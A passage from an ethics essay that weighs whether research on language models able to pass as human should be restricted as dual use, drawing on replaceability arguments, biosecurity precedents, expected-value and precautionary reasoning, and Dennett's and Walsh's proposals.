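Holding the tool back prevents 40 per cent of the expected harm, even though someone else will probably publish it. It also deprives the public of 40 per cent of the tool's benefits, if those would have arrived at a steady rate too.

Premise 3 is the moral one, and consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences, accept it. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, defends their position but thinks people are too quick to treat a small difference as none. He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. Their consciences are clear because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers still lose their entire lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit did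 a hundredth of the total harm.

The same reasoning applies to publications that each add a small risk when those risks add up to a large harm. The researchers can't all count their own share as zero. An election is different because a single vote usually doesn't change who wins.

Glover also looks for side effects that could justify George's refusing the job. George might find more useful research, which the keener chemist would never have done. His refusal might make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he took the job and deliberately worked slowly, the pretence might make him less honest elsewhere. Williams distrusts such arguments because people often cite unlikely effects to support the respectable answer. He also doubts that George's choice would influence anyone. Glover accepts that for an obscure scientist with a family to feed, the balance may favour taking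 the job.

For a consequentialist, "someone else would do it anyway" is a good defence when the facts support it. The same reasoning gives George a duty to take the job, because doing so keeps the keener chemist out. A careful laboratory could likewise argue that it must build a more convincing model before a careless laboratory does.

Williams objects that this ignores the idea that each person is specially responsible for their own actions rather than other people's. He connects this idea with integrity. George would spend his working life acting against his convictions because of what another chemist would otherwise do. Glover calls a similar idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him.

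Glover objects that people who live by this principle may avoid doing wrong themselves while letting others suffer for it. In another of Williams's examples, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting one himself. If he refuses, soldiers will shoot them all. The objection is serious if Jim refuses, but much weaker against a researcher who declines to train a more convincing fake person. If someone else really will do the same work, the public will still get its benefits, so it loses nothing when the researcher refuses.

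People who care about complicity can also point to the five stabbers. Each could truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but few people would accept that as a defence. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) explains why such cases trouble consequentialists, who can't condemn any of the individual acts even though together they have a terrible result. On the other side, the philosopher Mark Budolfson argues that nobody is required to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile. A researcher with plenty of other projects loses little by refusing, and so can reasonably decide on grounds of integrity. George has much more to lose. In either case, integrity gives a person a reason to refuse, but it gives a government little reason to impose a ban, because a ban needs to prevent some harm to be justified.

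### When everyone reasons this way

The argument from replaceability is most dangerous when a whole group accepts it. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, can each publish a method that makes models more convincing. The table ranks the outcomes for each laboratory from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first.

| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A publishes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

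A does better by publishing, no matter what B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore publish and get 2, although both would have gotten 3 if they had held back. Each can truthfully say that the other would have published anyway, but only because the other reasons the same way.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Michael Smithson uses the same kind of table in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* to discuss stocks of smallpox. He distinguishes two motives that keep players in the dilemma. Greed is the hope of gaining by publishing alone, and fear is the worry of being the only one to hold back. If each laboratory would rather both held back than publish alone, only fear remains, and reliable evidence that the other is holding back should be enough to reassure them. If greed remains, an agreement needs penalties as well as this evidence.

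Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't solve the problem. Glover points out that a country in a nuclear stand-off might ask this, conclude that it should disarm, do so alone, and be destroyed. So a consequentialist whose restraint would achieve nothing need not follow Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose as if for the whole field. But a researcher who would like everyone to hold back can still say so publicly and support an agreement. If enough others join, it will no longer be true that someone else would do the work.

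### Weizenbaum's refusal

Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, dismissed the argument that others would do the work anyway. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* he described the belief that technology is inevitable as a tranquilliser for the conscience. He named two kinds of work that researchers should either refuse or approach with great caution. One was replacing a person with a computer where the relationship depends on respect, understanding and love, as some psychiatrists hoped to do with programs like ELIZA. The other was work with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, especially if it met no pressing human need. His example was speech recognition, which he thought would make it much easier to monitor people's conversations.

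John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied in a hostile review that computer therapy would be moral if it cured people. This doesn't fully answer Weizenbaum, who objected to replacing a human therapist with a computer even if the treatment worked. A clinical trial showing that a chatbot relieves depression would not settle whether a person in distress is owed another person's attention.

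McCarthy also warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by those in power. Glover raises the related problem that anyone who wants a list of absolutely forbidden acts needs a principle for deciding what goes on it. Revulsion is not a reliable one, since an atheist with a strict upbringing may feel guilty about missing church and is right to ignore the feeling.

Speech recognition shows how hard Weizenbaum's second test is to apply. The technology made surveillance easier, as he predicted. It also meets needs he foresaw less well, giving deaf people live captions and letting people who can't use their hands write.

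Other critics of forbidding research are talking about legal bans. Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope, as summarised by Kaffee and colleagues, argue that bans are hard to enforce across borders and soon go out of date. Weizenbaum was mainly asking scientists to refuse as individuals, which they can do despite these difficulties.

### Responsibility that people share

Miller's account of collective responsibility starts from joint action, in which people depend on one another to achieve a goal that none could achieve alone. Hundreds of scientists mapped the human genome this way. People who act jointly can be jointly responsible for the result, even if each contributed very little. Miller thinks scientists share a duty not to give others the means to do great harm, and that they need to meet it together, through education and regulation.

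It would be odd to blame the whole field for a particular swindle, because rival laboratories have no shared goal of making fraud easier. But Miller distinguishes responsibility for a harm from responsibility for failing to take adequate precautions against it, and he puts many dual-use cases in the second group. Laboratories can be jointly responsible for that failure even if none of them wants to do harm.

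Miller notes that companies fear losing business to less scrupulous competitors, academics compete for status and grants, and governments want their own industries to stay ahead. He therefore doubts that scientists can be left to regulate themselves, or that national governments will always regulate them well enough.

*When Intent Isn't Enough* (Williams-Jones, 2026) argues that looking at researchers' intentions misses much of the risk, which arises as knowledge moves from one setting to another and people adapt it, with nobody overseeing the whole process. Williams-Jones would ask who could notice a risk at each stage, and whether they have the means to act on it.

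Hasan and colleagues, for example, later used the San Diego transcripts to make models more human-like. An ethics board that considered only the researchers' intentions could have approved every step, but it might have restricted access to the transcripts if it had also considered what others might do with them.

If everyone shares responsibility, each person may wait for someone else to act. Williams-Jones recognises that shared responsibility can go unmet, but he doesn't say how much each person must give up to prevent this. Uniacke's two conditions help here. The duty is strongest for people who can foresee a serious harm and would supply the means for it, particularly if they could withhold those means without giving up much. Premise 6 is therefore true of a group about to publish the weights of a model trained to seem human, and of the funders and managers who could stop it. It gives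 someone who works on translation little reason to change jobs.

### What researchers believe

Most researchers who have answered surveys on the subject accept some responsibility for misuse. In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, 59 per cent of respondents thought it unethical to build easily misused systems. The survey's main results cover 327 people with recent publications in the field, a much larger sample than in the two surveys devoted to dual use.

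Kaffee and colleagues advertised their survey on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists between April and June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, only 48 completed it, nearly all of them in Europe or North America. Dual use was somewhat or very important to the work of 77 per cent, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. About a third (31.8 per cent) took no steps against misuse, and 22.7 per cent tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Even in a random sample of 48 people, the 77 per cent would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This sample was not random, and people who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish, so the share of the whole field that takes no steps may be higher than 31.8 per cent. However, one person who finished wrote, "Please don't ruin science," so not everyone who did was sympathetic.

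In October 2024 van Miltenburg sent a survey to a mailing list of 400 to 500 specialists in computer-written text, and 23 replied. Two rejected the question about harmful effects. One compared the technology to a hammer, and the other saw nothing that set text generation apart from other technologies. Only seven said that some topics in the field were ethically or legally out of bounds. Their examples included impersonation, manipulative persuasion and encouraging people to form attachments to AI companions. Van Miltenburg thought there could be good reasons to study any of these, with care.

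None of these surveys can establish that researchers have a duty, since people may deny a duty because it would be inconvenient or profess one because it sounds responsible. The surveys are better evidence that researchers get little help. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institution's support on questions of harm to society. One possible remedy is a board that reviews a project's effects on society when researchers apply for funding, while they can still change the plan without abandoning a finished model. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tried this, and researchers changed their proposals in response.

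## Whether dual use alone justifies restricting research

Some people may want to restrict research on models that pass as human just because it is dual use and people will misuse it. They are relying on premises 1 and 2 alone, so they must assume that the other four don't matter, or that they are automatically true of any work dangerous enough to be called dual use.

### Knives, hammers and a threshold

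The simplest objection to restricting research for dual use alone is that everything is dual use. One of van Miltenburg's respondents gave hammers and kitchen sinks as examples. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) gives the example of kitchen knives, which account for at least half of knife crimes, although nobody expects the manufacturer to be held responsible for a stabbing. If the possibility of misuse were enough to justify restriction, governments would have to restrict knives, road maps and the postal service.

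This argument shows that the possibility of misuse isn't enough by itself to justify restricting research, but not that all dual-use work should be unrestricted. For example, governments allow quarries, but not schoolchildren, to buy explosives.

One can also accept that all research is dual use and conclude that oversight should be wider. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* argues that American biosecurity rules rely too heavily on lists of known germs. Officials spend most of their resources on research they already know might be worrying, so new dangers are most likely to arise in research that nobody is checking. But a check that applies to all research has to take little time and effort, so it could be an hour's discussion at the start of a project but hardly a licence requirement.

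Almost anything, even a hammer, can be misused, so most bioethicists apply a threshold based on how serious and likely the harm is. The bioethicist David Resnik has warned that a definition covering every remote risk would burden harmless research, while a fixed list of microbes or chemicals would miss equally dangerous work in other fields. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest counting a technology as dual use only if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. On this view, the worry about dual use properly began when scientists learned to work with anthrax and typhoid as weapons, even though armies had thrown diseased corpses into besieged cities for centuries.

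### Dual use research of concern

American officials call work above their threshold "dual use research of concern". *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* quotes the definition from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. The term covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or technology that others could directly misapply to pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to health, farming, the environment or national security. "Directly" excludes basic discoveries that would need years of further work, and "broad" excludes things like kitchen knives, whose misuse causes only limited harm.

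The best-known test of the policy came in 2011, when the board reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The researchers had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. By 2016 doctors had recorded 854 human cases of ordinary H5N1, and 52 per cent of the patients had died. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) gives a range of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths for a human pandemic with a similar fatality rate. It also notes that the laboratory strains were less deadly, at least to ferrets.

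The board recommended that the journals leave out key details. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it had no legal power to insist. The board reversed its advice in 2012, after the researchers had revised the papers. In *H5N1 Avian Flu Research and the Ethics of Knowledge*, Resnik (2013) thought that leaving out the details would have been reasonable if it hadn't raised practical and legal problems, and so favoured full publication. The government paused its funding for such experiments in 2014, then lifted the pause and introduced new rules in 2017.

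Research that might have helped someone kill millions of people therefore led to a review and a pause in funding, but no permanent ban. The government may have been too lenient, as Evans and colleagues think. They point out that the editor of *Science* said he would have published an earlier paper on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus even if the board had voted against it. Still, the people who invented the dual-use label never treated it as a sufficient reason to stop the work.

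The dual-use label has not worked very well even in biology. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, conclude that it failed to clearly identify which research needs extra scrutiny. Part of the trouble was vague guidance. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that scientists were told to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of damage.

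### Whether language models meet the criteria

Grinbaum and Adomaitis nevertheless want to extend the framework to language models. They wrote a counterpart to each of the seven kinds of worrying experiment that the biosecurity board had listed. The last column of the table applies their idea to the narrower ability to pass as human.

| Experiment in biology | Grinbaum and Adomaitis's counterpart | Does passing as human fit? |
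|---|---|---|
| Makes a germ or toxin more harmful | Models make disinformation and cyberattacks more effective | Yes for fraud, uncertain for politics |
| Defeats immunity or vaccines | Models outpace watermarks and fact-checking | Yes, especially in short messages |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways | Yes, since the ability consists of evading detection |
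| Spreads more easily | Models disguise malicious intent and write faster than people can control | Partly, since operators still have to find an audience |
| Infects new hosts | Cheap models let more people carry out attacks | Yes, but existing models already do this |
| Makes a population more susceptible | People rely on AI text and lose trust in sources | Unclear, since evidence on trust is poor |
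| Creates a new germ or revives an extinct one | Models develop new abilities that cause new harms | Mostly no, since romance fraud is old |

Grinbaum and Adomaitis apply the idea of new hosts to attackers, which is a loose fit because a germ's hosts are its victims. A closer match would be the poorer and warier people whom scammers can afford to pursue once conversation costs little.

A more serious difficulty is that Grinbaum and Adomaitis mostly describe what language models in general can do, whereas the biological categories describe what an experiment changes, such as giving a virus the ability to spread through the air. A paper on Finnish grammar and a paper on imitating lonely widows would therefore get the same label. As with calling a hammer dual use, the label would not separate dangerous work from harmless work within the field.

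The board's definition is more useful when applied to one project at a time. For example, Hasan and colleagues released human-like models, and a fraudster could foreseeably use the weights directly to do significant harm. Whether the consequences would be broad depends on what the weights add to a good persona prompt, which is probably not much. A study that only reports how often judges are fooled doesn't meet the requirement of direct misuse, because nobody can directly misapply that result. A cheap method for imitating a particular person's voice in live conversation would fit the definition much better, at least while banks accept a familiar voice as proof of identity.

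Grinbaum and Adomaitis don't think the dual-use label implies prohibition. They want developers to test models for deliberate abuse and publish the results with the model, to watermark text, and to agree on how developers and users share responsibility. They concede that the American framework works mainly through government grants, which private AI companies don't need. They see part of its value as symbolic, as a sign that politicians take the technology seriously. But if every language model carried the label, researchers would soon ignore it.

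### Mousepox and romance fraud

In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed mice, including some that had been vaccinated or were naturally resistant. They had altered the virus in the hope of making mice infertile, as a form of pest control. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the same technique might produce a smallpox virus that can infect vaccinated people.

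Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, observe that biological weapons could replicate themselves. If every infected person infects three others, one case leads to 59,049 new cases in the tenth round, with no further effort by the attacker. A fraudster who cheats ten people a month has cheated 100 after ten months, because the victims don't go on to defraud others. Software can also copy itself, and more copies of a model can hold more conversations, but each scam still needs an account and a way to collect the money.

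Rumours are a partial exception because people pass them on. The fake recording about La Paz's water supply could spread without further help from the operators who released it. But a government can try to slow a rumour by denying it the same day, which would not work against smallpox.

How fast harm spreads also affects how much evidence a government can wait for. Fraud losses build up over months and leave traces in bank records, so officials can watch them and respond, but an epidemic might spread before they can act. It is therefore more reasonable to wait for evidence about chatbots than about viruses, except when a laboratory is about to release model weights that it can't recall.

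Restriction is also easier in biology. The United States had about 1,500 high-containment laboratories in 2014, according to testimony that Evans and colleagues cite. Inspectors can visit that many laboratories, but not every computer that might hold a downloaded model. Mousepox research is therefore a poor precedent for restricting conversational models, because the case for restricting it rests on harm that spreads by itself and on work that few people can do.

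### Expected value

A threshold marks the research that deserves a closer look, but it doesn't settle what to do about that research. One way to decide is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, works through a simplified case about a flu virus. A research project has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. In lives saved, the project's expected value is:

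0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500

Abandoning the project has a value of zero, which is higher than the expected value of continuing, so the scientist should abandon it even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack.

The result depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. If it were 2 per cent, the expected value would be +500 and the scientist should go ahead. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, call assessing risks and benefits probably the most complicated part of applying the American policy. Douglas accepts that such estimates are often wrong, but is willing to treat the total as an imperfect guide.

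The same method can compare policies for research on models that pass as human. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the research would add benefits of B = 150 and harm from misuse of H = 100. A policy that prevents a share p of the harm and loses a share q of the benefits has a net value, compared with doing nothing, of:

net value = pH − qB

Suppose restricting the research would lose 30 per cent of the benefits, and nobody is sure whether it would prevent 10 or 80 per cent of the harm. Suppose also that a milder measure, such as a disclosure rule combined with payment checks, would prevent 50 per cent of the harm and lose 5 per cent of the benefits.

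| Policy | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction that mostly fails | 10 | 45 | −35 |
| Restriction that mostly works | 80 | 45 | +35 |
| Milder measure | 50 | 7.5 | +42.5 |

The benefits of the research outweigh the harm in this example, so premise 3 is false as it stands. Yet a restriction that mostly works is still better than doing nothing, because it removes most of the harm but less than a third of the benefits. Premise 3 should therefore compare the harm a restriction would prevent with the benefits it would remove. Total harm and total benefits matter only for a ban that would end all of the research and everything that comes from it.

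The restriction that mostly works is still the wrong choice, because the milder measure does better. Adopting both would be slightly worse than adopting the milder measure alone, which leaves 50 units of harm and 142.5 units of benefit. If the restriction then removed 80 per cent of that harm and 30 per cent of those benefits, it would prevent 40 units of harm but lose 42.75 units of benefit. Someone who proposes a restriction therefore needs to compare it with the measures that already exist, rather than with doing nothing, to show what it would add.

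### What the answer depends on

In this example, the result depends most on the share of harm that the restriction prevents. The restriction has to prevent 45 per cent of the harm to break even with doing nothing, and 87.5 per cent to match the milder measure. For typed conversation, the share is probably low because people have already downloaded capable models. For an ability that only one laboratory has, it could be high for a while.

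The size of the harm, H, matters less than its prominence in public debate suggests. If the restriction prevents only 10 per cent of the harm, H would have to rise from 100 to 450 before restriction was as good as doing nothing, and the milder measure would by then be worth +217.5. A greater danger strengthens the case for whichever measure works best. But if the restriction prevents 80 per cent of the harm, it overtakes the milder measure once H passes 125, so the ranking would reverse if the true harm were more than a quarter above the estimate of 100.

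The ranking depends almost as much on the benefits lost. A restriction that prevented 80 per cent of the harm and lost only 20 per cent of the benefits would be worth +50, more than the milder measure. This favours narrow restrictions, such as withholding the weights of one model trained to seem human, over limits on conversational research in general.

Douglas reviews other objections to expected value without saying which succeed. One is that there may be no common scale for comparing a stolen pension with a student's relief from anxiety. Another is that people may care about risk as well as the average outcome. Douglas imagines research with an even chance of a good use worth 100 and an even chance of a bad use worth −100. Its expected value is zero, the same as doing nothing, but there is a 25 per cent chance of getting only the bad result, so a cautious person would rather not do the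 research. Such caution matters a great deal for a possible pandemic but less for fraud, where thousands of separate losses add up to a fairly predictable total.

Calculating expected value also takes time and expertise, but Douglas points out that it can be the standard for judging decisions even if nobody calculates it each time. Researchers could follow simple rules, such as keeping the weights of deliberately human-like models off public websites, and refer only hard cases to a committee.

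### Precaution

Some people prefer a precautionary principle when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but there are at least 20 versions of it. Clarke's *The Precautionary Principle and the Dual-Use Dilemma* sorts them into three types that have little in common besides their name, and they lead to very different policies for language models.

| Type of principle | Clarke's example | What it would mean for models that pass as human |
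|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | The Rio Declaration of 1992 | Governments should adopt cost-effective safeguards without waiting for proof that chatbots increase fraud |
| The burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead | The Wingspread Statement of 1998 | Laboratories should show that a release is acceptably safe |
| A small doubt is enough to stop the activity | The declaration of a 1994 conference on threatened seas | Laboratories should stop if the worst case is serious enough, whatever the benefits |

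The Rio version of the precautionary principle is sensible and compatible with weighing costs and benefits. It supports disclosure rules and payment checks more readily than limits on research, because they cost less. The Wingspread version is harder to apply. Nobody can prove that a conversational model won't help a fraudster, so the resulting policy depends on how much proof a regulator would accept.

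Only the strict version of the principle would make dual use a sufficient reason to restrict research, and Clarke argues that this version contradicts itself. A country that is short of energy can build nuclear plants, burn more fossil fuel or persuade people to use less power. Each option carries some serious risk, including social unrest if people have to go without, so the strict principle forbids all of them. It likewise forbids both releasing a therapy chatbot, because someone might adapt it to swindle people, and withholding it, because someone with depression might go without help.

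Defenders reply that the principle should apply only to risks above some threshold. But if the threshold is too high, the principle will not cover the dangers that worry them, and if it is too low, the principle will contradict itself again. Nobody can tell where to set the threshold when the probabilities are unknown.

People seldom notice this problem because they usually apply the principle to one vivid risk at a time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Clarke cites an estimate that this caused about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of that year, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. A widely reported chatbot scam could have a similar effect on policy, because newspapers would describe the victim but not the people who went without a tool that was never released.

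Kuhlau and colleagues wrote a precautionary principle specifically for dual-use biology. It obliges scientists to take precautions that address any serious and credible concern about a threat to health and security. Clarke finds this too vague. If it means that serious risks need serious remedies, ordinary cost–benefit analysis already implies that. If it means that research must wait until every concern has been addressed, it contradicts itself in the same way as the strict version.

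It could also be a reminder to scientists to take misuse into account. Clarke asks whether they need one. Judging by Kaffee and colleagues' survey, some language researchers evidently do. But a reminder to consider the harm is not a reason to stop the research.

### A presumption in favour of free inquiry

Another approach holds that researchers should be free to investigate and publish unless doing so would cause grave harm. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* in 1859. He argued that a silenced opinion may be true, and that people who never hear a false one may forget why they believe the truth. He also accepted that the police may stop someone from shouting to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor, though a newspaper may print the same claim.

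In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher used Mill's reasoning to limit free inquiry further. Mill valued freedom because it lets people shape their own lives, which gives little reason to protect research that is likely to leave disadvantaged people worse off. Kitcher still thought a legal ban would probably do more harm, and left it to researchers to abandon such work.

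Evans and colleagues explain how governments could protect free inquiry without making that protection absolute. They worry about a simple cost–benefit test because authoritarian governments routinely justify censorship by describing the dangers of what they censor. Regulators also have bad incentives, since they get blamed if they allow research that leads to a disaster but seldom get credit for a benefit that arrives ten years later. Researchers who can't predict a regulator's decision may avoid harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

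They borrow their solution from American free-speech law. The most intrusive restrictions would have to serve a compelling social interest, be narrowly tailored to it, and be the least restrictive means of achieving it. A restriction that scores 35 when a milder measure scores 42.5 fails the last test. This approach differs from expected value when the numbers are close. Suppose that no milder measure exists and the restriction would prevent half the harm, for a net value of +5. Someone who follows expected value would restrict the research, but someone who presumes in favour of free inquiry would not, because a gain that small could easily be an error in the estimates.

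Evans and colleagues also use a distinction drawn by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. A liberal government may ban instructions for making bombs at home, because this limits access to a dangerous tool. It may not ban political writing on the ground that it might persuade readers to turn violent, because this takes away people's right to decide for themselves what to believe.

Research on models that pass as human falls on both sides of this line. Weights that a fraudster can use immediately are more like instructions. The harm is less grave than a bombing, but nobody's freedom depends on being deceived by an invented fiancée. A government that suppressed a study of persuasive dialogue because voters might believe a machine's arguments would come much closer to banning the political writing, since voters are entitled to hear good arguments from any source.

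A presumption of this kind limits what governments may do, but it doesn't excuse scientists from thinking about misuse. Douglas (2014) argues against the view that scientists may ignore how others will use the knowledge they produce. Douglas finds that even the best defence of this view, which leaves other people to consider those uses, has little practical importance for dual-use research.

### Who gains, who loses and who decides

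Comparing total benefit with total harm doesn't show who receives each. Evans (2015) objects in *Dual-use decision making* that multiplying the size of harms and benefits by their likelihood neglects important social factors. A company may earn most of the profit from a more human-like model while lonely or elderly people suffer most of the fraud. The victims did not agree to that exchange, and a larger profit for the company does not compensate them.

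One response is to give more weight to losses among people who gain nothing. If each unit of harm counts double, H rises to 200. A restriction that prevents 80 per cent of it is then worth +115, compared with +92.5 for the milder measure. But a restriction that prevents only 10 per cent, because fraudsters keep the models they already have, is still worth −25. Concern for the victims therefore supports restriction only if it prevents enough of the harm.

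Another response is to compensate victims. Britain's refund rule moves much of the loss from victims to banks, and a government could ask AI companies to contribute. That would be fairer than leaving victims with the loss, and it would give the companies a reason to prevent fraud.

Restricting research also does harm, because it reduces the help available to people who need it with writing and to speakers of languages that models handle badly. Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn that strict rules could shut out less established research teams, which find it harder to comply. A large company can hire lawyers to handle the paperwork, so a rule meant to restrain it could protect it from competitors.

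Douglas leaves open whether experts or a political body should make these decisions. Researchers know best how easily others could reproduce a result, but they want to publish, and they may lack access to information about security threats. Companies want to sell their products. Evans and colleagues explain why a regulator leans toward restriction, and they would therefore keep it independent of short-term political pressure.

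The American biosecurity advisory board was not fully independent of the research it reviewed. The National Institutes of Health funded that kind of research and also chose the board's members. In 2014, as concern about such research was growing, the agency dismissed the remaining original members. A board that an AI company appoints to review its own models would have the same weakness.

For models that pass as human, a better panel would include researchers, representatives of the groups that fraudsters target, and people from banks and the police, who see the losses. It could have the power to delay a particular release for a fixed period and would have to publish its reasons. Elected politicians should decide how much benefit to give up for how much safety, since expertise in language models doesn't qualify anyone to make that choice for other people.

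### When the possibility of misuse could be enough

There is still a serious case for the view that dual use can suffice. Suppose that a million people could use some discovery, and that only one in 100,000 of them would want to do harm with it. The chance that at least one person would is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

If enough people have access to a discovery, someone will misuse it, so when a single misuse would be catastrophic, there is no need to estimate the likelihood of misuse separately. The harm may also be so large that a restriction is worthwhile even if it prevents only a small part of it. If the harm (H) is 1,000 and the benefits (B) are still 150, a restriction that prevents only 10 per cent of the harm and loses 30 per cent of the benefits has a net value of +55. Evans and colleagues make this kind of argument about research that could kill billions of people.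 They think a government could justifiably censor such research even if some of the information escaped.

Dual use alone justifies restricting research only if a few misuses would be enough to cause enormous and irreversible harm, the discovery is not yet public, few other groups are close to making it, and no milder measure would offer comparable protection. An easy recipe for vaccine-resistant smallpox might meet all these conditions.

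Dual use alone does not justify restricting research on models that can pass as human in typed conversation. Someone will certainly misuse them, but each misuse does limited harm, and the models are already public. The answer would change if, for example, a laboratory found a method of persuasion that changed most people's minds within minutes, had a lasting effect, and let one operator reach a whole country at once. In the British experiments, most of the persuasive effect wore off. The answer would also change if a system could imitate any official in a live call well enough to make hospital or power-station staff follow dangerous orders, and the staff had no other way to check who was calling.

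Even then, the restriction might need to last only until a defence was ready. Evans and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found what seemed to be a new form of botulinum toxin, the most lethal toxin known, with no effective antitoxin. The researchers agreed to keep its genetic sequence secret, then published it in June 2015 after tests had shown that an existing antitoxin worked against the toxin.

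## Deception and consent as separate objections

The case for restriction has so far rested on serious harm from misuse. Even if fraud and propaganda by machine were rare, someone could still object that a machine posing as a person deceives everyone who talks to it, and that those people never agreed to this. They would not need evidence that machines sway votes or take people's savings, but they would have to explain what is wrong with a deception that leaves nobody worse off.

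### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines that pass as human "counterfeit people" in an essay for The Atlantic in 2023. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wanted governments to outlaw both making them and "passing along" those that others had made. He based this proposal on the treatment of counterfeiting money, which governments punish severely because it weakens the trust that society depends on.

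On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher reduces the essay to a principle and a prediction. The principle is that governments should outlaw anything that risks undermining democracy or freedom. The prediction is that counterfeit people will undermine both. Dennett supports the prediction in steps:

- People instinctively trust anything that behaves like a person.
- As counterfeits spread, people have to check whether each stranger is real, and eventually they may be unable to tell.
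- The companies and governments that control the machines exploit this trust to manipulate people.
- People find it too hard to protect themselves, stop paying attention and become passive.
- Democracy suffers, because it needs informed citizens who can consent to how they are governed.

The principle is too broad. Television and political parties can also undermine democracy, so a government that followed the principle would have to ban them. If Dennett meant only large risks, he needed evidence that this one is large. The step about manipulation is also a claim about misuse, and most of the influence operations that companies have caught had little visible effect. The philosopher Eric Schliesser rejects the last step, arguing that democracy requires citizens to consent but not to be well informed.

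Only the step about having to check every stranger would still hold if misuse were rare, because a million friendly bots with honest owners would create the same uncertainty about who is human as a million hostile ones.

Some philosophers accused Dennett of contradicting himself. He had long argued that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that people can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. They asked why a chatbot that meets this standard should count as a counterfeit person. Danaher replies that having beliefs is not enough to make something a person, and that personhood may also require sentience and a sense of oneself as lasting through time. The accusation is also beside the point for deception, since a machine with real beliefs would still mislead people if it told them it was a nurse from Leeds.

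Dennett's comparison with money gives only limited support for punishing people who build machines that can pass as human. Film studios print prop banknotes, and nobody is cheated unless someone spends one. Governments forbid forgery itself because a perfect copy of a banknote has almost no honest use, whereas a language model that convincingly plays a patient is obviously useful for practice. The comparison therefore better supports punishing people who pass a machine off as human.

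Dennett also wanted to discourage people from building such systems. In an interview quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he said that making an AI more human should be "a mark of shame, not pride". By that standard, the training Hasan and colleagues did would be shameful even if no fraudster ever downloaded their models.

### A red flag for machines

The computer scientist Toby Walsh had proposed a milder law eight years earlier in *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015). He named it after a British act of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. His law has two parts. Designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Several governments have since adopted versions of the second part for chatbots. The first part is stricter, because it limits what people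 may build even if the system identifies itself.

In most of Walsh's examples, no one acts maliciously. A driver who knows that the car ahead drives itself can expect it to stop at a red light. Online poker players would like to know whether an opponent can calculate odds all night without tiring. Someone who mistakes a limited program for a person may rely on abilities it doesn't have, which may cause accidents. In each case, people lose information they would have used to decide what to do.

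Walsh concedes that a machine posing as human might make interactive fiction more engaging and, more controversially, be a better companion for an elderly person. He also admits that his law would cause problems for Turing tests. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) notes that Turing's game directly challenges the idea that nobody should design a machine to be mistaken for a human. Walsh expected researchers to replace such tests with tests of particular skills. But a regulator can't use a test of arithmetic or translation to find out how easily people mistake a machine for a person, so an exemption for volunteers would be a better solution.

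The history of the red flag is also a warning, since Walsh accepts that the 1865 act restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it. Parliament withdrew the requirement in 1896, and he thinks society might likewise repeal his law once people are used to living with AI.

### Ability, concealment and trust

Dennett and Walsh leave open whether the wrong lies in a machine's ability to pass as human, in hiding that it is a machine, or in damaging the trust that other people rely on. Four cases help to separate these possibilities.

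| Case | Is someone deceived about the machine? | Did they agree to that? | Who else could it affect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer in a Turing test picks the machine as the human | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| A novelist uses a model to write a character's letters | Not about the character | Not needed | Nobody |
| A bank's bot poses as a customer to waste a fraudster's time | Yes | No | An innocent caller whom the bank mistakes for a fraudster |
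| A hidden bot gives someone on a forum good advice | Yes | No | Everyone else on the forum |

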